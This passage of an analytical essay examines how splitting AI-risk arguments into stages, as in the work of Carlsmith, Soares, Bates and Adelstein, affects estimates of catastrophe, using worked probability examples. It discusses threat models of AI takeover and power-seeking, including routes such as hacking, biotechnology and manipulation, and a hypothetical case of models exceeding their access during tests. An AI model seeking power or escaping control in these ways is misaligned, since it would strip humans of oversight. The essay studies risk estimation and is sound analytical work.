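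Soares would describe the premise differently again. He expects alignment to be too hard to finish between when the first team gets a sufficiently capable AGI and when someone deploys a dangerous one, though he doesn't expect it to be harder than any technical problem humanity has ever faced. Carlsmith expects years of work with systems advanced enough to provide useful data, and long delays before large-scale use. So part of their disagreement about "hard" is about how much time is available.

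In an invented example, alignment takes either two or six years of work, and the time available is either one or four years, with all four combinations equally likely. The work finishes in time only if it takes two years and four are available, so it fails in 75% of cases. If alignment is just as difficult but the time available is four or eight years, the work fails only when it takes six years and four are available, which is 25% of cases.

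No single unit is best by every criterion here. "The work finishes in time" has about the right level of detail, because the outcome depends on it. For anyone who wants to intervene, difficulty and time are better units, since they have different causes. Carlsmith remarked that the difficulty of alignment seems largely unrelated, in the world itself, to when AI arrives and how well civilisation responds.

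The *disempowerment* premise partly overlaps with the premise before it. AI could hardly disempower humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage, though it could do that much damage and stop short of disempowerment. The damage is a milestone on the way to disempowerment. Listing it separately doesn't make disempowerment less likely, just as marking the halfway point of a marathon doesn't make a runner less likely to finish. A milestone should have its own probability if something new can stop the process after that point.

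In this case the new obstacle would be a frightened world, but Soares doubted that it would be much of an obstacle. He described COVID-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and bet that the world still wouldn't end gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before governments regain control by switching off the internet. He thought this could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb countries that build large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but predicted that it won't happen, because few systems could do that much harm without being able to do more.

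Whether these two premises are separate causal units therefore depends on how quickly AI goes from dangerous to unstoppable. If that takes years, people have time to respond and the premises are separate, but if it takes a weekend, they are practically one event. Carlsmith was sympathetic to Soares's point and was considering changing his probability for disempowerment to reflect it.

This premise also contains an OR over the ways AI might overpower people. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the claim that AGI can quickly outperform humans "has a disjunctive character" because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If three advantages each had an independent 60% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be about 94%, and removing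 one would lower it only to 84%.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mackie later held that, in our ordinary idea of causation, a cause is necessary in the circumstances, meaning that the effect wouldn't have happened without it. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* points out that overdetermination is a problem for this view. If speed and mathematical ability would each have been enough, neither was necessary.

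The MIRI argument supports only part of the premise, because AI could outperform humans at science without taking power from them. Soares thought that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics were easily enough for AI to take power. Carlsmith agreed that nanotechnology and biotechnology seemed uniquely frightening, especially with unlimited hacking. Without them, he found it harder to tell a convincing story in which AI wins through persuasion, economic output or captured weapons. If most of the probability comes from two or three routes to power, the total number of routes matters less.

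### Three items from Soares's list

One item on Soares's list requires alignment researchers to spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it, which is a conjunction over all the lethal problems. If researchers have a 95% chance of spotting each problem in time, given that they spotted the previous ones, their chance of spotting all of them is 60% for ten problems and 36% for twenty. Individual problems would be more natural units, since researchers can find one and miss another, but nobody knows how many there are. An estimate therefore has to treat the item as a whole, and whoever gives it should say roughly how many problems they have in mind.

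He also asks that management be able to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones. This item has its own mechanism, the way an organisation makes decisions, and a company could improve it by bringing in outside reviewers. But its link to survival isn't very stable. Good judgement could save everybody if the researchers have both a real solution and a fake one. If they have only fake ones, managers with good judgement will wait, which helps only if rivals wait too.

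Another group of items requires the team not to split up, leak its technology or leak its insights. A company would guard against each of these in a different way, but they all matter because they can shorten the team's lead over its rivals. Soares contrasts having three years to work out alignment with having six months. Treating the three items as strict requirements would count a leak that shortens the lead by a month as fatal. If the team had an 80% chance of avoiding each event, given that it had avoided the previous ones, its estimated chance of failure would be 49%, even if most leaks were minor. "The team keeps its lead for long enough" is closer to what survival depends on.

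So one of Soares's items may stand for dozens of requirements, while three others may amount to a single requirement. The number of items on his list is a poor measure of how conjunctive survival is, and the number of Carlsmith's premises is a poor measure of how conjunctive catastrophe is.

### One project or many

Carlsmith's fourth premise is that *some* deployed systems seek power with high impact. This is an OR across systems, so its probability depends on the number deployed. If each system had an independent 1% chance of seeking power this way, the probability that at least one would do so is about 10% for ten systems and 63% for a hundred.

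It therefore matters what counts as one system. Copies of the same model have the same training and much the same flaws, so a million copies are closer to one chance of failure than to a million separate ones. Their failures can still differ because they get different instructions and work in different places. A model is a more natural unit than a copy, and a project, with its own staff, training methods and security, may be more natural still.

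Some people use this to argue that the risk is conjunctive within each AGI project and disjunctive across projects. For one project to cause a catastrophe directly, its AI must be the kind of agent that would have a reason to take over if misaligned, its developers must fail to align it, it must get access to real-world resources, and it must be powerful enough to succeed. For the first AGI project, one proponent put the conditional probabilities of these steps at 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%, which multiply to about 5%. A much more pessimistic set, 65%, 85%, 85% and 95%, still gives only 45%.

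Humanity has to survive every project, however. With a 5% risk from each of twenty independent projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A series of projects that are each 95% safe can have a total risk of 64%. Listing what must go wrong, as Carlsmith does, suits a single project, but the whole series is better suited to Soares's approach of listing what must go right.

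The 64% figure is based on the assumptions that the twentieth project is as dangerous as the first and that the projects are independent, which they may well not be. The proponent estimated a total of only about 25%, expecting developers to get better at alignment and monitoring with practice and the outcomes to be highly correlated. Improvement alone could lower the total to about that level. If the first project has a 5% risk and each later project is a fifth less risky than the one before, the total over twenty projects is 22%.

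The argument also assumes that there will be a series of projects. If the first sufficiently capable AGI either destroys humanity or stops anyone else from building a dangerous one, only one project matters, and there is no OR across projects. The proponent once believed something like this, but came to think it less likely after seeing evidence that AI capabilities would advance more gradually.

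Even in a series, projects aren't the only possible units. Carlsmith doubted that deployment would be a single irreversible step. He expected developers to try systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and withdraw them when they see problems. If each project makes five such deployments, a 5% risk per project is the same as about 1% per deployment, and the total across twenty projects, or a hundred deployments, is still 64%. Applying the 5% to each deployment instead gives 99%, which repeats the reverse fallacy.

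If most of the risk comes from the number of projects, limiting that number may also change the risk from other routes to catastrophe. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures against one AI disaster can make another worse. Restricting frontier models to governments and trusted companies would probably reduce the number of projects, but it could also concentrate power, and that worry is a reason to spread AI more widely. Even when two sets of causes have quite different mechanisms, the same policy can lower the risk from one and raise the risk from the other.

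### The objection from "grue"

All of this relies on telling natural events from artificial ones, and that distinction may depend on our language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make a similar point. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".

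"Grue" means green if examined before 2050 and blue otherwise, and it sounds artificial because its definition mentions a date. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with these words would define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the word defined with a date.

The same trick works on a catastrophe and a coin. Call a future *paired* if catastrophe and heads both occur, or if neither does. Then

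Catastrophe = (paired and heads) or (not paired and tails)

Someone whose basic words were "paired" and "heads" would think of catastrophe as the odd compound. A test of whether events can be fixed independently doesn't rule out this choice of words, because "paired" and "heads" can each be true or false whichever value the other takes.

Peter Spirtes showed a similar result for causal models. Two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that there is no "correct" set. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models, a widely used class of statistical models, and examines how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, could help in choosing between the sets.

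The best reply starts from what people can do. Suppose a government closes a reckless laboratory, which makes catastrophe less likely however the coin lands. The closure makes a paired future less likely if the coin lands heads, but more likely if it lands tails. Speakers of both languages have the word "heads", so both can notice that only the effect on catastrophe is stable.

A more thorough translation that also replaced the words for coins and laboratories might hide this difference. But speakers of the new language could still close the same laboratories, and they would have to agree with us about how likely catastrophe is after each possible action. Those facts don't depend on vocabulary, and a division into units is useful to the extent that it summarises them simply.

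Usefulness depends on a purpose. Woodward accepted this, but he had broad goals in mind, such as explaining causes rather than merely predicting. He argued that once we choose the goal, the system under study determines which variables serve it. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the dependence of causal claims on a chosen set of variables. It treats interventionism as a theory with the practical aim of defining concepts that help people reason about how they could change things.

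Which events are natural units depends on what a person can change. A safety manager at one company can improve its tests and security, so the natural units for that job are the conditions within a project. A minister who can license or ban projects needs to know how many there are and how risky each one is. The two could divide the same risk differently without either being wrong, so Carlsmith's "true conjunctiveness" can't be a single number of premises that every good formulation must have. But they can't both be right if one thinks a leak alone would be fatal and the other thinks a leak would be harmless without a misaligned model.

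## How dependence between events changes the total

Even with well-chosen units, the separate probabilities don't determine the total, because it also depends on how often the events occur together. The 64% chance that at least one of twenty AGI projects causes a catastrophe, given a 5% risk each, assumes that the risks are independent. The chance would be 5% if all twenty catastrophes occurred in exactly the same futures, and 100% if no two ever occurred in the same future.

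### How far dependence can move a total

Suppose survival has three requirements, and humanity has an 80% probability of meeting each one. In 100 equally likely futures, each requirement fails in 20. If no two requirements ever fail in the same future, 60 futures contain a failure, and humanity meets all three requirements in the other 40. If the three always fail together, only 20 futures contain a failure, and humanity meets all three in the other 80. So the probability of meeting all three can be anything from 40% to 80%. If the requirements are independent, it is 0.8³, or 51.2%.

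The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out these limits for any number of events, building on the work of George Boole:

max(0, P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)) ≤ P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ the smallest P(Aᵢ)

the largest P(Aᵢ) ≤ P(A₁ or … or Aₙ) ≤ min(1, P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ))

The lower limit for AND follows from the upper limit for OR by De Morgan's rule. An AND fails only if at least one of its parts fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the parts' separate chances of failing. If three requirements each have an 80% chance of being met, each has a 20% chance of failing. These sum to 60%, so the chance that all three are met is at least 40%.

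With more events, the limits can become too wide to be of much use.

| Requirements | Lowest chance of meeting all | If independent | Highest chance of meeting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 80% | 40% | 51.2% | 80% |
| 6 at 80% | 0% | 26.2% | 80% |
| 12 at 80% | 0% | 6.9% | 80% |
| 12 at 95% | 40% | 54.0% | 95% |

If survival has twelve requirements, each 80% likely to be met, the risk could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how the requirements are related.

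These limits apply to unconditional probabilities. If each 80% is conditional on meeting the earlier requirements, the numbers already account for the dependence, and 6.9% is exact. Carlsmith's percentages are conditional in this way, so a correlation between his premises doesn't by itself make his 5% too low.

Dependence can also make events less likely to occur together. A trillion-dollar accident might frighten governments into controlling AI, which would make a later takeover less likely. But most of the argument about AI risk is over common causes, which raise or lower the probability of several events at once.

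### One cause behind three events

Take three events with a single common cause, which has an even chance of being present. If it is present, each event has a 90% probability, and if it is absent, each has a 10% probability. Apart from this the events have nothing to do with one another. Each has an overall probability of 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. The probability of all three is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 0.365

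Multiplying 50% by itself three times gives 12.5%, about a third of the right answer.

Now suppose a catastrophe requires three failures: developers miss a dangerous flaw, regulators miss it too, and the emergency response doesn't work. If a careless society is a common cause of all three, the dependence between them raises the risk from 12.5% to 36.5%.

Suppose instead that the events are requirements for survival: developers must catch one flaw, regulators must catch another, and emergency responders must deal with a third. The common cause is now a competent society. Dependence raises the chance of survival from 12.5% to 36.5%, and so lowers the risk from 87.5% to 63.5%.

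Ignoring a common cause of this kind makes the outcome that requires every event on the list look too unlikely. That outcome is catastrophe in a layout like Carlsmith's and survival in one like Soares's.

The chain rule gives the right answer as long as the conditional probabilities are right. Out of 100 futures, the first event occurs in 50, and the common cause is present in 45 of those. So once the first event has occurred, the common cause is 90% likely, and the probability of the second event is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two events, the common cause is almost certain, and the third event is 89% likely. The product of 50%, 82% and 89% is again 36.5%.

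The relative gap widens as the list grows. Six such events have a 26.6% chance of all occurring, compared with 1.6% if they were independent. For twelve, the chances are 14.1% and 0.02%.

### Soares's answer to the "dual fallacy"

Soares, writing as So8res, raised this problem against himself in the post that lists his requirements for survival. He had warned other people about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he asked whether he was now committing the "dual fallacy" by making survival look hopeless with a list of requirements that are probably correlated.

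He agreed that the problems are correlated. If humanity can solve one, that is evidence that it can solve the others, so survival is more probable than the product of the probabilities of solving each one. He added that listing more problems could never lower his estimate of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

But he thought the common cause was in its bad state. As he described it, the US government responded to COVID-19 by banning private tests, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and telling citizens not to use it. Most of the technical work on aligning AGI came from his own small community, and most of that work didn't seem to him to be trying to engage with the lethal problems. He also didn't expect a shock to help. Around the 2012 US presidential election, he had seen pressure building among voters and hoped it would produce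 two better parties, but the 2016 election was not the result he had hoped for.

An example with invented numbers shows how he could accept the objection and keep his conclusion. Suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity will be competent about AGI. If it is, it has a 95% chance of meeting each of twelve requirements, and if it isn't, a 50% chance. Then

P(survival) = 0.05 × 0.95¹² + 0.95 × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.027

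Each requirement has an overall probability of about 52%, so multiplying all twelve as if they were independent gives a 0.04% chance of survival. The common cause makes survival more than sixty times as likely, but it lowers the chance of ruin only from 99.96% to 97.3%. Ruin becomes less than 90% likely only if the chance that humanity is competent rises above about 18%. The charge of a dual fallacy is therefore correct about the multiplication, but it barely weakens his pessimism, which depends on the 5% chance that humanity is competent.

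His claim about adding more problems holds only if competence makes success on every item practically certain. Otherwise, a longer list lowers the total. In this example, even a competent humanity meets all twelve requirements only 54% of the time, and with 24 requirements it would succeed only 29% of the time. A firmer limit on how far the total can fall comes from the possibility of avoiding the alignment problem altogether, for instance by accurately emulating human brains before anyone builds AGI. Soares mentioned this possibility but wasn't optimistic about it.

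He also said his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else. He suspected that many people assume this competence in the parts of the problem they know least. In his account, technical people see that the technical work is in a bad state but imagine that the policy experts have things under control, and the policy experts make the opposite mistake.

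It isn't clear that competence is one thing. The pandemic that produced the failures on Soares's list also produced effective vaccines within a year. When Soares argued elsewhere that society squanders every warning, Carlsmith pointed to the reaction to the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were far smaller disasters than COVID-19. (A strong reaction isn't always a wise one, as Grossi's worry about abandoned reactor research shows.)

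Humanity's uneven competence is a reason to give individual requirements better odds than if humanity were uniformly incompetent. But it also weakens the correlation between requirements, which makes it less likely that all of them are met. A world that does half of its tasks well, at random, would almost never succeed at all twelve tasks on a list.

### Links that exist only in our uncertainty

General competence is a cause in the world, but Carlsmith described a different kind of link in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He saw little connection in the world between the difficulty of alignment and the quality of society's response, but he said his probabilities for the two could still be linked in a more "epistemically-flavored" way, through the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

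Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that alignment is extremely hard and that civilisation will handle the problem badly. If he is right about the first, that is a reason to trust him more about the second, even if neither affects the other.

Carlsmith noted that one event can raise the probability of another even in his example of the lightning, the shark and the lottery, which he chose because the three events are separate. Suppose someone predicts all three, and you then win the lottery. That gives you reason to take seriously the idea that this person can foresee the future, and so to think the shark attack is more likely.

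Soares argued that the future usually surprises people, so if the first one or two stages that someone predicted do happen, the reasoning behind the prediction was probably at least partly right, and the later stages deserve higher probabilities than they would otherwise get. Carlsmith agreed. His main candidates for a common factor were Yudkowsky being right in general, a fast or concentrated take-off (in which AI becomes very powerful quickly or in few hands), and general civilisational incompetence.

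The arithmetic is the same whichever kind of link is involved. In the three-event example, the "common cause" could be the correctness of a theory, and the probability of all three events would still be 36.5%. The kind of link matters when someone tries to change the outcome. If three requirements for survival all depend on a competent government, improving the government makes all three more likely to be met. If the only link is that the same pessimist made predictions about all of them, there is no shared cause to improve. Solving alignment through hard work won't make regulators any quicker. Discovering that alignment had been easy all along would be a reason to doubt the pessimist's view of regulators, but it wouldn't change how quickly they act.

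Carlsmith suggested an argument that turns the link into a premise. The first step is that AGI arrives by 2070. The second asks how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI are right about the probability of doom once it does. This avoids a long chain, but it needs a branch for the case where they are wrong, because catastrophe could happen anyway. Suppose AGI arrives, there is a 20% chance that they are right, and the risk is 90% if they are right and 5% if they aren't:

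0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22

Most of the 22% comes from the 20%, which is a judgement about how much to trust a group of people. Carlsmith's six premises are open to the multiple-stage fallacy, but they at least focus the reader's attention on AI.

### When a stage comes true

Suppose a reader now grants Carlsmith's first two premises, that it will be feasible to build APS systems by 2070 and that there will be strong incentives to do so. If the other four figures stay as they were, the risk becomes

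0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

It has gone from about 5% to about 10%. Should the other four figures stay as they were?

Carlsmith's later figures should stay the same if they were right and the reader has learned only that the two premises are true, since he made those figures conditional on the premises. But the figures may have been wrong. Yudkowsky complained that forecasters don't revise their beliefs enough when they merely imagine a surprise, and the three-event example shows how large the error can be.

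| Events that have occurred | Chance that the common cause is present | Chance of all three events | Chance if the events were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| One | 90% | 73% | 25% |
| Two | 98.8% | 89% | 50% |

Someone who gave each of three events a 50% chance, then saw the first one happen and left the other two at 50%, would put the total at 25% when it should be 73%.

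In practice, people who learn that a premise is true also learn when and how it came true. Carlsmith's first premise is true whether APS systems become feasible in 2030 or in 2069, and whether that happens after a sudden jump or after years of practice with weaker systems. The date mattered to Soares, who said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

In another invented example, the 9.9% is an average over two views of AI. The pessimistic view has a 10% chance of being correct, and the remaining risk is 70% if it is. If the other view is correct, the remaining risk is 3.2%. Suppose the first two premises come true through a sudden jump in ability, which was four times as likely on the pessimistic view. The chance that this view is correct rises from 10% to 31%, and the risk rises to about 24%. If the premises instead come true in a gradual way that was four times as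 likely on the other view, the chance that the pessimistic view is correct falls below 3%, and the risk falls to about 5%, the same as Carlsmith's total before any premise was assumed to be true.

The superforecasters who reviewed his report also changed their estimates for the later premises. Between 2022 and 2023, their median probabilities for the first two premises rose, which by itself would have raised the product of the medians from 0.9% to 1.1%. The product fell to 0.2% instead because the medians for the last three premises all dropped, so a rise in the early stages needn't raise the total. These changes can't show how anyone ought to update, because the forecasters hadn't seen either of the first two premises come true and the 2023 figures include answers from additional people.

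### Two accidents with one contractor

A shared supplier is a possible common cause that is easy to overlook. Suppose models from two rival AI developers each get into an outside company's computer systems during a safety test, and the same contractor helped run both tests. A mistake by the contractor may largely explain both accidents, in which case they are weaker evidence that current models are dangerous than two unrelated accidents would be.

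Say there is a 10% chance that the contractor's test set-up has a fault that gives models access they shouldn't have. With the fault, each test has a 50% chance of ending in such an accident, and without it, 1%. Each test then has a 5.9% chance of an accident overall. If the two tests were independent, the chance of both going wrong would be 0.35%. Because both tests share the possible fault, the chance is 2.5%, and if both do go wrong, it is more than 99% likely that the set-up has the fault.

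With these numbers, people should expect an accident in about half of the contractor's other tests, but they have learned much less about tests run elsewhere. The models' behavior still matters, since a model given too much access has to use it to cause an accident, and in this example half of them don't. The developers may also train their models in similar ways, which would be a second common cause. Testing the same models with another contractor, and other models with the same contractor, would help distinguish the two causes.

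### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

In the earlier example, one common cause changed the probabilities of all three events. Suppose instead that each event has its own cause, so one event can have a probability of 90% while another has a probability of 10%. The three causes might be how hard alignment is, how useful planning agents are, and how governments behave, and someone might be equally unsure about each. Each event's probability still averages 50%, but there are now eight equally likely combinations. If the events are failures that must all happen, the risk in each combination is as follows.

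| Failures with a 90% probability | Number of combinations | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

With 1,000 futures for each of the eight combinations, catastrophe happens in 729 + 3 × 81 + 3 × 9 + 1 = 1,000 of the 8,000 futures. The mean risk is therefore 12.5%, the same as if each failure were known to have a probability of 50%.

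The median risk is much lower. Half of the combinations have a risk of 0.9% or less and the other half have a risk of 8.1% or more, so the median lies between those two figures. The mean is higher because 729 of the 1,000 catastrophes come from a single combination.

If the three events are requirements for survival, the table gives the chance of survival instead. The mean risk is then 87.5%, and the median lies between 91.9% and 99.1%. The same uncertainty puts the median risk above the mean in this case, and below it when the events are requirements for catastrophe.

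### Bates's 1.6%

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* drew on this gap between the mean and the median. It calculated a "best estimate" of about 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation whose own central estimate was 15%, given that someone builds AGI.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises but dropped the 2070 deadline and separated out-of-control AI from deliberate misuse. Multiplying the typical answers together gives 18.7%.

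Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when there ought to be many. They had pointed out that the *average* number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance of finding none. Bates had a computer pick one person's answer to the first question at random, another person's answer to the second, and so on, then multiply them. It did this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in just over half of these simulated worlds and 50% or more in around 5% of them.

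The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks was 9.65%, but Bates used the geometric mean of the odds for his headline figure. Calculating it means converting each probability into odds, multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability. Very low probabilities have much more influence on this average than on the arithmetic mean. In the table above, where the arithmetic mean is 12.5%, this method gives 3.2%.

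If the simulated worlds stand for ways the world might really be, anyone who accepts the simulation should put the probability of catastrophe near 10%, not 1.6%. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points by themselves, which is already more than 1.6.

Bates chose the geometric mean of odds because some forecasters consider it a good default for combining several people's forecasts of the same event. But each of the 5,000 forecasts he averaged was pieced together from several people's survey answers, so none was any one person's forecast. Almost everyone who took the survey put the risk above 1.6%.

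Combining stage estimates from different people at random also removes the dependence between them. Suppose half of a group give 90% to each of three stages and the other half give 10%. Their totals are 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 12.5%. As in the common-cause example, the estimates are correlated because one factor affects them all, in this case each person's pessimistic or optimistic outlook. Bates acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle" when the answers are correlated, though he thought the correlations in his survey were too weak to overturn his conclusion.

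The correlations between each person's answers were strong enough to change the total. Multiplying each person's own answers, instead of mixing answers from different people, raised the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to about 17.3%. The geometric mean of the odds rose less, from 1.6% to about 2.3%. But the correlations could come from a habit of optimism or pessimism rather than knowledge of how the stages are linked, so 17.3% isn't necessarily the better figure.

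A few extreme answers also had a large effect on the 1.6%. After Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of the answers to each question, the figure rose to about 7%. He also had to change answers of 0% to 1%, because a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero.

His broader argument, that people should look at the whole range of possible risks, holds up better. He compared the situation to buying a house with a fire risk of about 10% a year. A builder then tells you that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and all the others have about 1%. You would want to find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell the house or stop worrying. (Until you do, an insurer should still charge you for a risk of 10%.)

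Bates found that one of the most informative questions was whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take power. The answer differed considerably between his low-risk and high-risk worlds, and he thought researchers had neglected the question.

Disagreement among survey respondents isn't quite the same as uncertainty about whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. One person might answer 50% because they think the outcome is pure luck, while another might answer 50% because they think the problem is either very easy or nearly impossible and can't tell which. Only the second person expects research to reveal whether the risk is low or high, but Bates's survey would record the same number for both.

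### Does inverting the argument invert the inequality?

If scattered answers lower the median risk in a list of failures and raise it in a list of requirements for survival, then Bates's optimistic result depended on which kind of list he used. In the three-event example, his preferred average would have given a risk of 96.8% instead of 3.2% if he had used a list like Soares's and received equally scattered answers about what must go right.

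One person who noticed this pattern explained it with Jensen's inequality. On this account, uncertainty about the probabilities lowers both the mean and the median risk in Carlsmith's conjunctive argument, and rewriting the argument as a disjunction reverses the inequality, so uncertainty raises both.

By Jensen's inequality, if a function's graph curves upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average input. The function *q*³ curves upwards for positive *q*. In the common-cause example, the same uncertain number *q* applies to all three events. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the average of *q*³ is 0.365, while the cube of the average is 0.125.

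| What is known about the three probabilities | Failures that must all happen: mean risk | Median risk | Requirements for survival: mean risk | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are 50%, and the events are independent | 12.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Each is 90% or 10%, separately | 12.5% | 0.9% to 8.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% to 99.1% |
| All are 90% or all are 10% | 36.5% | 0.1% to 72.9% | 63.5% | 27.1% to 99.9% |

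Independent uncertainties about the individual probabilities don't change the mean risk in either layout, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. A shared uncertainty raises the mean risk when catastrophe requires every step to go wrong, and lowers it when survival requires every step to go right. The claim is therefore wrong about the mean, including the direction in which shared uncertainty moves it.

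The claim is right about the median as long as the uncertainties are independent. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, and because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The midpoint between 90% and 10% is 30% on a logarithmic scale, compared with 50% on an ordinary scale. Three stages at 30% multiply to 2.7%, which falls within the range for the median.

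"Turning the argument upside down" is ambiguous, though. If it means negating Carlsmith's premises, the median can't change, because the risk in every combination stays the same. The median rises only if someone replaces his list of failures with a list like Soares's, of things that must all go right.

In the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, doom is a conjunction, as catastrophe is in Carlsmith's layout, because all four stories must fail for it to happen. This is easy to misread, since "Doom, unless one of these four things saves us" sounds like the pessimist's layout. If each of the moderate optimist's 50% figures is an even chance of 90% or 10%, independently for each story, the mean risk is still 6.25%, but the median falls to 0.8%.

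## A five-stage estimate rewritten and tested

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, also built an estimate from survival stories. He listed five things that could each save humanity from misaligned AI and calculated a 2.6% chance that all five fail. The estimate comes from his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Adelstein of the multiple-stage fallacy in his early 2026 reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

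### What the 2.6% covers

The estimate covers misaligned AI killing everyone or taking control of the world from humans. It excludes people misusing AI, to which Adelstein gave a separate, higher probability of about 8%. His review set no deadline, and when Harms asked what period the first stage covered, Adelstein said any time "till the very distant future". Carlsmith's original 5% covers only the period to 2070. A longer period leaves more time for a catastrophe, so Adelstein is more optimistic relative to Carlsmith than the two figures suggest.

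Adelstein stated his stages as ways to survive, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed. Negating them gives the chain for catastrophe:

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.026

The table breaks down the chance of survival by which of the five things succeeds first. The last column shows what the total risk would be if that thing had no chance of succeeding and the other percentages stayed the same.

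| What saves humanity | Chance, if the earlier ones fail | Share of all futures | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 63.0% | 8.6% |
| Better alignment methods work in time | 70% | 18.9% | 8.6% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
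| Total | | 97.4% | |

Ordinary training accounts for 63 of the 97 points of optimism, partly because it comes early in the list. In the last column it ties with better alignment methods. If neither had any chance of working, the risk would be 29%, so Adelstein's low figure depends mainly on his belief that one or the other will align AI.

The first and last items matter much less. When Adelstein raised his probability that AI could defeat humanity from 70% to 80% in January 2026, his total rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

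A commenter under Harms's reply defended this kind of argument with De Morgan's rule, writing that the case for doom is mostly a conjunction, so the case for survival is mostly a disjunction. That describes Adelstein's list correctly, but the list would have the same form if its stages had much higher probabilities. Adelstein himself pointed out that five stages at 90% each would give a 59% risk.

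Harms's many objections fall into three groups. He would divide the chain differently, he doubts that Adelstein's percentages account for the earlier failures, and he thinks some of the percentages are too high.

### Where to divide the chain

Harms asked why ordinary training and better methods are separate stages. He suggested merging them into one, with a 91% chance that at least one of them works (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). The total risk stays at 2.6%, but Adelstein has a harder number to defend. Someone comfortable giving each stage 70% may hesitate to give 91% to "we will align AI in time, by whatever method". Lowering that estimate to 80% would raise the risk to 5.8%.

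There is some reason to treat ordinary training and better methods separately, because better methods could work through mechanisms that ordinary training lacks. Adelstein hoped for lie detectors trained on AI systems that practise deception, and for AI that does much of the alignment research itself, either of which could succeed after ordinary training had failed.

The shutdown stage is harder to separate from the first one. Adelstein listed a global ban as one reason nobody might ever build superintelligence, and a shutdown after a near miss would also have to end in something like a ban. Harms argued that for the shutdown to be a separate stage, the AI must already be superintelligent and yet weak enough for people to catch. He would move it into the first stage, as one of several reasons humanity stops. "People stop in time" seems more natural as a single stage, since either way the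 same governments would have to agree to much the same rules.

Because the period is open-ended, it is also strange for the chain to end at a shutdown, since a catastrophe could still follow. In a paraphrase that Adelstein accepted, Harms described the ban as slowing development until people solve alignment. If the 60% includes solving alignment, the estimate doesn't need to change. If it covers only the shutdown, and a quarter of shutdowns were eventually followed by a catastrophe, the risk would be 3.8%.

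Harms wondered whether the last stage also belongs with the first, because an AI that can't outdo humans at everything isn't fully superintelligent. This merger is less convincing, because an AI could be far cleverer than any person and still lack an easy way to kill everyone, which is the case Adelstein had in mind.

None of these changes adds a new way for catastrophe to happen, but Harms also thought Adelstein had left some out. Even if most superintelligent systems are aligned, a single power-hungry one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could destroy all life. People might also lose control gradually, as AI outcompetes them or they give up more and more of their humanity to keep pace. Both could happen in futures that Adelstein counted as safe, so catastrophe may not require alignment to fail in most systems.

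To illustrate, suppose that where AI is mostly aligned, there is a 5% chance that one rogue system causes a catastrophe anyway. This number is invented. The two alignment stages supply 81.9% of all futures, so the omitted route adds

0.819 × 0.05 = 0.041

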